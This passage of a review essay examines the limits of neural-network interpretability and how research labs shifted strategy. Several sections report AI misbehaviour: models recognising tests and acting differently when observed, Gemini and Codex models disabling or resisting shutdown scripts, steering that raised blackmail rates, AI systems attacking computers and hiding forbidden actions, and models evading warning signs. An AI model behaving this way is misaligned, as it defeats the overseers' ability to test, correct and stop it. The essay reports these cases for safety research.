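The theorem assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

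The user sees only the scores and must decide between two behaviours inside the range, such as an output that rises with income and one that falls. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user correctly chooses it. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. For any rule the user might follow, the theorem states:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

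Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

The reason is easy to see with a single feature. Suppose the only reference input is 0, the applicant's value is 1, and there are two possible models:

$$f(z) = z, \qquad g(z) = \begin{cases} 4z & \text{if } z \leq \tfrac12 \\ 3 - 2z & \text{if } z > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature's value from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of *f* to 1.1 and lowers the output of *g* to 0.8. Conversely, changing *f* only below ½, so that it outputs 5 at 0, makes the score −4 even though *f* stays the same near 1.

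Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion does not follow from the scores alone.

Requiring a guarantee to hold for every possible model is strict, since training might rarely produce the models that violate it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method's scores could be used to tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the feature mattered much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was harsh because it evaluated single pixels, while people usually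 read a saliency map by region.

Some narrower questions can still be answered despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. A gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, given ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs. This check never gives a false alarm and finds over 90% of real effects, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

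*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. A gradient is not informative if we know only that the model is differentiable, because the slope at one point doesn't limit what the function does a short distance away. By the same definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. The paper also derives conditions under which such explanations become informative, which require knowing more about the model in advance.

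### Two ways to have too many explanations

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. If researchers can observe only *a* + *b*, for example, no amount of data will determine *a*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of networks and distinguishes underspecification from overdetermination.

Underspecification means that the evidence fits many explanations. Take XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

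- (*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*)
- (*x* AND NOT *y*) OR (*y* AND NOT *x*)

They agree on all four possible inputs, so even a complete record of inputs and outputs cannot show which one a network uses.

Overdetermination means that several mechanisms are present and each is enough by itself. In the network from the first section, for example, two nodes both copy the input, and either one alone gives the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit does not give a unique answer, because the two one-node circuits are symmetric and no unbiased rule can choose between them. Each circuit also leaves out half of the mechanism.

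### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough that their explanations could be enumerated. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections as if it were a complete network, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates consistent with their activations. The average circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

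They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which patching the chosen neurons from one input into another changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, some for each algorithm.

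The problem grew with network size. Going from two neurons per hidden layer to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and keeping only the sparsest explanations did not narrow them to one.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that a single gate has so many explanations partly because the task is simple, with only four possible inputs. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

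Later work suggests that the problem also occurs in larger models, though its frequency varies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Networks that behave identically can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks all reached 100% accuracy on a task. The smallest set of units carrying the relevant variable had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

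Such differences matter less if the components implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a study that followed Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components sometimes changed, but the algorithm remained stable. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know how a model solves a task, but not for someone who plans to monitor or edit a particular attention head.

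### Any algorithm in any network

The algorithm itself can also be an artefact of the search. Distributed alignment search, the method for finding directions to patch, rests on a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some reversible mapping φ translates its activations into the algorithm's variables and interventions then have matching effects. To swap one variable, researchers translate the activations from two inputs, replace that variable's value in one with its value from the other, and translate back:

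$$h' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(v_{\text{source}},\, r_{\text{base}}\bigr), \qquad \phi(h) = (v, r)$$

Here *v* is the variable and *r* is everything else. In the usual method, φ can only rotate the activations, but the theory does not require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order. Every layer must also keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. Under these conditions, φ can act as a lookup table that labels each input's activation with whatever values the algorithm requires and translates each swapped combination into an activation that gives the required answer.

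They then tested whether such mappings could be learned in practice, using the task of choosing the right name in a sentence. Their algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With small reversible neural networks as φ, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. These models cannot do the task at all, so the problem also occurs outside the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

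The flexible mapping had evidently learned the task itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's large probes had memorised random labels. It did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from its training data.

### Replies and their costs

One reply is to restrict the mappings. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear ones where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Researchers must then assume part of what they want to discover, and may miss anything stored in another form. Small recurrent networks, for example, can store sequences non-linearly. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that there was no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

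Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) considered a network in which one direction separates inputs by some property and another steers the output. They proved that if the inputs are separated clearly enough, a reversible linear mapping can join the two directions into what looks like a single feature, even if the network never connects them. The diagonal patch that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case of this construction, which also works when the steering direction is one that the network normally uses.

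To demonstrate this, they searched a Pythia model for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". They found a mapping that made patching the subject's gender change the verb's number. The mapping was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, adding a linear transformation of two coordinates.

A similar mapping in Llama 3.1 8B was more plausible. It seemed to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition, and patching it changed the tens digit as expected. But when the researchers deleted the mapping's two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Accuracy therefore hardly depended on those two dimensions, although other parts of the model may have compensated for their loss.

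Rotations alone worked less well in both cases, so a tighter restriction helps. But *Parasite Features* includes a similar theorem for rotations that holds under stricter conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that matching effects under intervention do not show where a network represents each variable.

Any restriction is an assumption, so readers need to know what it is. Lin and Liu audited ten mechanistic interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. An audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed such a section.

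Another reply is to run more interventions, which is the main remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes for overdetermination. This works in the two-node network. If one candidate explanation is exactly right, extra interventions can eliminate its rivals but never add new ones. However, interventions take computing time, and the right ones are hard to choose in a large network. The kind of intervention also matters. Swapping in values from other inputs cannot refute the mappings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because those mappings match the algorithm on every such swap. When several explanations survive, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

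The third reply is to give up uniqueness and judge explanations by their use. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* develops this reply in response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which it compares to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations trivially. The paper accepts that even a contrived mapping shows how to control a network, and so counts as implementation in a minimal sense. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

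Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child really uses that algorithm, it should still work when arrows replace the faces. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. By this standard, the flexible mapping that failed on new names was a poor explanation, despite its perfect score on familiar ones.

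If explanations are judged by their usefulness, the verdict depends on the purpose and on which inputs someone thought to test. Two incompatible explanations can predict every tested case equally well and still disagree about an untested one. This may not matter to an engineer who wants to adjust a known behaviour, but it seriously limits an auditor who wants to know what a model will do in unfamiliar conditions.

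## What research groups did after disappointing results

When a method fails a test, researchers can look for a better one or give up the aim it served. In 2025 and 2026, interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from trying to explain networks completely, while researchers at OpenAI and Goodfire kept trying.

### Google DeepMind puts less work into SAEs

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find a way to turn any activation into readable concepts, which would have made many other interpretability problems easier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind published on 1 December 2025, explains that the team measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. New designs improved this score, and SAEs still worked when the team applied them to frontier models. But the researchers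 did not know how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They now think they learned little about that in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper.

They learned more once they tested SAEs on practical tasks. SAE probes were worse than plain probes at detecting harmful requests, and SAEs did poorly at making a model forget selected knowledge. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. In an exchange with Marks, one team member explained that the probing experiment was only part of the reason. Researchers kept finding defects in SAEs, such as absorption and missing concepts, and the few successes on practical tasks seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, the team member wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

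The team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing experiment. One researcher who had worked on it lost confidence in interpretability more broadly and did little mechanistic work afterwards. The team as a whole still considered SAEs useful for suggesting hypotheses, but thought they did not justify so much of the field's effort. The team also cited a result in favor of SAEs, which made better classifiers of personal information except when all the data was in English.

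Marks thought that some of these results should count against more than SAEs. He reasoned that if a method unrelated to interpretability does a task better, the task did not need interpretability, whichever tool the researchers had tried. He counted probes among these unrelated methods when people use them only as classifiers. He thought that researchers who had hoped for "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes, had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had treated SAEs as a rough way to group activations, so he had fewer hopes to give up. In his view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

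### The pragmatic turn

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had also dropped the aim of complete reverse-engineering. Under its new approach, pragmatic interpretability, a project starts from a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't try methods on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

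Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team tries to check after two weeks whether a project is making progress. It treats a correct prediction about the model's behavior as a better sign of progress than a claim that a latent is meaningful.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrates the approach with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

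$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

Here *h* is an activation during the evaluation and α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The DeepMind team would once have expected SAEs to help with such an abstract concept, but the SAEs did no better than the subtraction.

It is less clear what the subtraction changed, because the direction might represent something besides awareness of the test. If so, removing it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but considers it important to check. It also reports that removing several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, whereas removing the successful direction made blackmail more common. So a model that stops mentioning tests will not necessarily behave as it would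 outside them.

The team did not need to look inside the model in one of its own cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation there. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the same explanation may not apply to every model.

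Some of the team's reasons for the pivot come from the failures of earlier methods. Dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Models now also work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes them much harder to trace than a model completing a sentence. Other reasons have little to do with failure. Current models do things that earlier ones did not, such as recognising tests, so researchers can study worrying behaviour directly. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years.

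Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In a milder joint statement, the team accepts that complete reverse-engineering might work with more time and investment, and wants it to remain one bet among several. The team answers "Maybe?" to the objection that it is just giving up, and concedes the point for complete reverse-engineering.

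### Objections to the pragmatic turn

The team acknowledges that researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting any closer to the real goal. A lie detector might catch every model that writes "I should lie now" but miss one that lies strategically. The team recommends the auditing game with a hidden objective as a proxy task, but semantic search could do much of the auditing because a small share of the training documents were obviously suspicious. The team doubts that semantic search would work on a real model with a hidden goal.

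*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader complaint that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then have to beat methods that skip this work. Projects survive if they beat those methods, whether or not anyone learned something about the model. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The description can include things that the activations do not contain, so it may fail both as an explanation and as a way to monitor a model.

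The complaint is unfair to part of the DeepMind proposal. The team accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving people, and it cares less about beating rival methods when a project aims to understand something. But the complaint is justified for ambitious reverse-engineering, because the team also wants to judge that work by how much it helps with tasks, and a partial explanation of a network may not help for years.

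A commenter on the team's post objected that researchers cannot choose the most important discoveries by their likely uses. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argued, could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants part of the field to do it. It argues that other researchers should move to pragmatic work because too many already follow their curiosity, but admits that it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

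Google DeepMind's team also describes a project that might have gone nowhere if it had followed the team's own rules and begun with proxy tasks. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it, which let them test practical questions, such as whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. The Google DeepMind team attributes such successes to the good judgement of Lindsey's group and its early access to new models, and does not expect most researchers to have the same advantages.

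### Anthropic turns to present safety work

Anthropic's team had long pursued a complete understanding of models. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented the team's work on superposition as a foundation for larger goals, including methods that would work on much bigger models. The team's later dictionaries and attribution graphs fitted its plan to split a model into readable parts and describe how they interact.

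Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues to do basic science, including new work that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may soon learn less from a model's outputs and written reasoning, because the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

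Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it, and Anthropic has to explain the causes to the public.

These reasons would apply even if the full decomposition of networks were going well, so they are weak evidence that it is going badly. They also show a limit of DeepMind's preference for simple methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but this works only while models write down what matters. In the 2025 exchange with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers had given this concern as a reason to continue with interpretability even where other methods currently suffice.

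### Groups that kept the ambitious aim

Four days after the DeepMind team announced its pivot, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than his team. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a programmer with a proper debugger may quickly discover several wrong assumptions. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

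The DeepMind team had argued that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Gao disagrees, because researchers can replace a model's activations with values simulated from a written explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance falls. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he can think of, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. The simulated neurons of Tigges and colleagues were a step towards passing the first test, but they are still far from replacing a whole network with its explanation.

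OpenAI's approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) force most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then prune the model to isolate the part responsible for a simple task. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao and colleagues report that the circuits in their sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

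The test of these circuits is also somewhat stricter than the one in the GPT-2 study. The researchers replace everything outside a circuit with its average over all the training text. The GPT-2 study used averages over sentences like those in the task, so the averages still contained the information that a name comes next.

The comparison also favours the new circuits because they come from models that OpenAI built to be readable, whereas GPT-2 was an ordinary model. Even in the sparse models, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao guesses that the method could extend to existing models, but concedes that it cannot scale to the most advanced ones by itself. He hopes first for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's earliest GPT model. OpenAI's researchers call their project "a very ambitious bet" in *Understanding neural networks through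 sparse circuits* and expect a long path to understanding their most powerful models. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for those models.

One reply to Gao questions whether aiming for full understanding of a model makes sense. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the model, it is impossible, because a model contains more detail than anyone can keep in mind. Plenty of time for each question wouldn't help, since the person would still have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might make the answer wrong. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is enough, it is hard to see how ambitious interpretability differs from pragmatic interpretability.

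Another reply is that developers who use a simple warning sign to select or train their models encourage models that hide the sign. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the problem, and might be harder to evade.

Goodfire has kept the ambitious aim too. Its *On optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, and the company expects to have the tools to make frontier systems understandable before superintelligent ones are in wide use. In October 2026, Cammarata's essay on neurons added a new argument for that aim. Like the DeepMind team, he wants researchers to rely less on dictionaries such as SAEs, but his reason is that networks were never tangled enough to need them. Researchers could then study the original neurons and circuits, with large numbers of AI agents running the experiments. testingthewaters regrets that nobody knows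 whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading labs' models, whose architectures are secret.

### Reading a change of plan as evidence

DeepMind's decision about SAEs is the easiest to assess, because the team published the experiments that influenced it. The team's later pivot depends much more on judgements about the future. Someone who accepts every negative result but expects AGI to take several decades could reasonably choose to spend longer on basic science. The team replies that research with frequent feedback progresses faster even over long periods, but this is a general belief about research that it did not test on interpretability.

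Employers and investors may also affect these choices. The DeepMind team says it has a lot of autonomy and denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google. Goodfire has a commercial interest in optimism about interpretability, and The Information reported that it was in talks with OpenAI. These possible influences make a group's choice of direction weaker evidence than the experiments it cites, but they don't mean that anyone's argument is wrong.

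The groups also influence one another. Nanda's main example came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Lindsey commented on drafts of the DeepMind post and Gao's reply, and Nanda also commented on Gao's draft. When DeepMind and Anthropic both move towards practical safety work, they may be responding to the same conversations as well as the same evidence.

Public statements are a poor guide to how many researchers have changed direction, because groups that have not changed have little reason to say so. When the DeepMind team announced its pivot, it had the impression that most people in the field still preferred curiosity-driven basic science.

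## Where overclaiming comes from

Most of the corrections in the earlier sections concerned the conclusions researchers drew about the network, not their measurements. Probes did reach 97% accuracy, and patches did change outputs.

Overclaiming was easy because the field had no agreed goal. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models, and that many declared their models interpretable without further argument.

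### Striking examples and persuasive pictures

Readers tend to conclude from a few chosen examples that something usually happens, when the examples show only that it sometimes does. The published attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, came from the minority of prompts on which the method worked well.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that a vivid picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They describe a neuron that responds to random static. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, because each pixel of the static varies around grey, which makes uniform grey the most probable image. But in an image of 10,000 pixels, the typical distance from uniform grey is about √10,000 = 100 standard deviations, so practically no real example of static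 comes close to it.

Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and to show how typical each example is. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing on random samples and reporting the failures.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020. A third of the papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, though that share fell over the period. About a fifth included a user study, and that share stayed flat. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a much lower figure, partly because it set out to cover the whole literature, while the 2022 review covered leading conferences. A tool for specialists doesn't have to help the public, but anyone who says an explanation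 helps people should test it on people. Leavitt and Morcos cite two such tests of saliency maps. The maps did not help people predict a network's answers in one test and helped only a little in the other.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. He found four, and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. Casper did not hand-pick these examples, but four papers selected by a word in the title and judged by one critic cannot show how common the problem was.

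### Hypotheses that nothing could refute

If no result could count against a claim, evidence that seems to support it is worth little. A vague enough explanation of a circuit, for example, passes causal scrubbing automatically. Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis in stages:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function." No experiment could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
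2. If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons. This is testable, but finding some says little about whether the network needs them.
3. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, deleting selective neurons should lower accuracy.
4. Deleting neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, deleting a combination that represents curves should do more damage.

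The last version specifies a result that would favour a rival explanation. Even the third version would have been a useful test of the sentiment neuron from 2017. Leavitt and Morcos report that when Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron in 2019, the network still detected sentiment about as well as before.

### Words and scores that claim too much

When a probe can read a property from a network's activations, researchers often claim that the network uses that property. This does not follow, and the networks trained only on past-tense sentences are a counterexample. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers either call the property "decodable" or intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses it.

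Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and, in their main count, found that 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method could support. A common case was writing "the circuit" when the experiment had shown only *a* circuit. When seven AI models coded the same claims from a fixed prompt, the figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Much depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. The paper's coding rules treat "encodes" as one of the strongest claims, while its checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association only. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps between wording and evidence to loose vocabulary more than to unreliable findings, and note that several groups had replicated one of the strongly worded papers.

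Scores can mislead in the same way as words. Researchers long treated good reconstruction as a sign that an SAE had found a model's concepts, until tests on artificial data showed otherwise. Joshi and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let *r* turn an activation *x* into latents and *q* turn the latents back. For any reversible function *a*:

$$\lVert x - q(r(x)) \rVert^2 = \lVert x - (q \circ a)(a^{-1} \circ r)(x) \rVert^2$$

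The right-hand side describes an autoencoder with scrambled latents and exactly the same error. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these scrambled versions but may leave more than one. Researchers therefore need a separate test of what the latents mean, such as one that uses data in which the concepts vary independently.

Labels for neurons and attention heads often go beyond the cases that researchers checked, as with the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed between collections of texts. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors. A neuron that activates for every doctor could equally represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first reading would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about men who are not doctors would help distinguish the two readings.

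A published label can fail a check on ordinary text. Earlier work had called one head in a small Pythia model a "previous-token head", but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* found that, across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### Missing baselines

A result that beats guessing may still be no better than a much simpler method. SAE probes, for example, turned out to be no better than ordinary probes once researchers improved the ordinary ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. The model's input vectors for the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation, and the figure was still about 38% after those vectors had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than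 the random ones, although the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would wrongly credit the trained layers with information that was already in the input.

To decide whether a trained network really beats its *B* randomised copies, the paper calculates:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

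Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

### One setting taken for all

Researchers can easily mistake a finding about one small model or one kind of text for a finding about neural networks in general. Influence functions passed a retraining test on a network with 2,616 parameters but later failed on deeper networks. Lee and colleagues report that even within one model, a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

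Studies of human users have the same problem. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that only 30.6% of 206 peer-reviewed papers restricted their conclusions to what they had studied, and only 17.5% justified their sample size. The standard for conclusions was strict, since writing "users prefer" instead of "users preferred" counted as generalising. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state where a result applies, such as English verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and to claim nothing beyond that.

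### Unstated causal assumptions

When a patch changes an output, researchers can conclude that the patched part normally does the job only if they assume that the patch did not open a route the model doesn't normally use. The size of the effect cannot confirm this assumption, as the patches to GPT-2's eighth MLP layer showed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise the point as "validation is not identification". A faithfulness score measures what happened under an intervention, which does not establish why the result singles out one mechanism.

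Lin and Liu's audits looked for sections on assumptions and also checked whether papers confused the two questions. In the closer audit of ten papers, five used a validation score as causal support without separating the questions, and three did so partly. The other two were both critiques of existing methods. In the audit of 30 abstracts, 19 or 26 confused the questions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between their two coders.

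Lin and Liu's closer audit is harsh on at least one paper, the study of GPT-2's name circuit by Wang and colleagues. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test in the study, although Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for completeness and reported large failures on the hardest version of the test. They also fault the study for not engaging with a criticism that appeared a year after it.

Lin and Liu's proposed standard is still reasonable. Authors would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Economists already state such assumptions. They still disagree, but critics can see which assumptions to challenge. Lin and Liu concede that the new sections could become boilerplate.

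### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts these problems into four kinds, which need different remedies. It treats an explanation *e* as a simplified model that answers questions about a network, such as what the output would be if a neuron were fixed at zero. The explanation's error is:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\bigr]$$

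Here μ says how much weight each question *q* gets, and *D* measures the difference between the two answers.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Earlier case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, random seed or settings | Circuits that changed when researchers resampled the data | Repeat the analysis and report the spread |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a large error | Linear explanations of non-linear models | Report the remaining error or permit richer explanations |
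| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations share the lowest error | A tiny network with 45,543 explanations | Ask more discriminating questions or report all the survivors |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The claim concerns questions that μ leaves out | Probe accuracy reported as use | Say what was measured and compare it with a suitable control |

The film-review network from the first section illustrates misspecification. If all four combinations of the two words count equally, the best explanation that gives each word a fixed score is 1.25 + 0.5*g* − 2.5*n*. It is wrong by 1.25 on each combination, because no fixed score for "great" can capture how "not" changes its effect. More data would not help, because it reduces only estimation error.

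Under the scheme, researchers should disclose their choice of questions, but they can still choose ones that favour their preferred explanation. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

### Agents that already know the answer

AI agents now do some interpretability research, and an agent's training data may include the published answer to the question it is studying. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six published circuits and asked it to find out by experiment what each part did. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones, and the agent seemed competitive with human experts.

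But when the researchers asked Claude directly about GPT-2's name circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. The agent had given little hint of this during its ordinary work. It never said it recognised the task, mostly used its own terminology, and made mistakes.

To see whether the agent relied on its experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the results by mixing in shuffled values:

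$$(1-\alpha) \cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy hardly fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. Noise would not have lowered accuracy if Claude had only been reciting from memory, so Claude did use the evidence. The flat stretch before the drop is ambiguous, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recognised the pattern through the noise.

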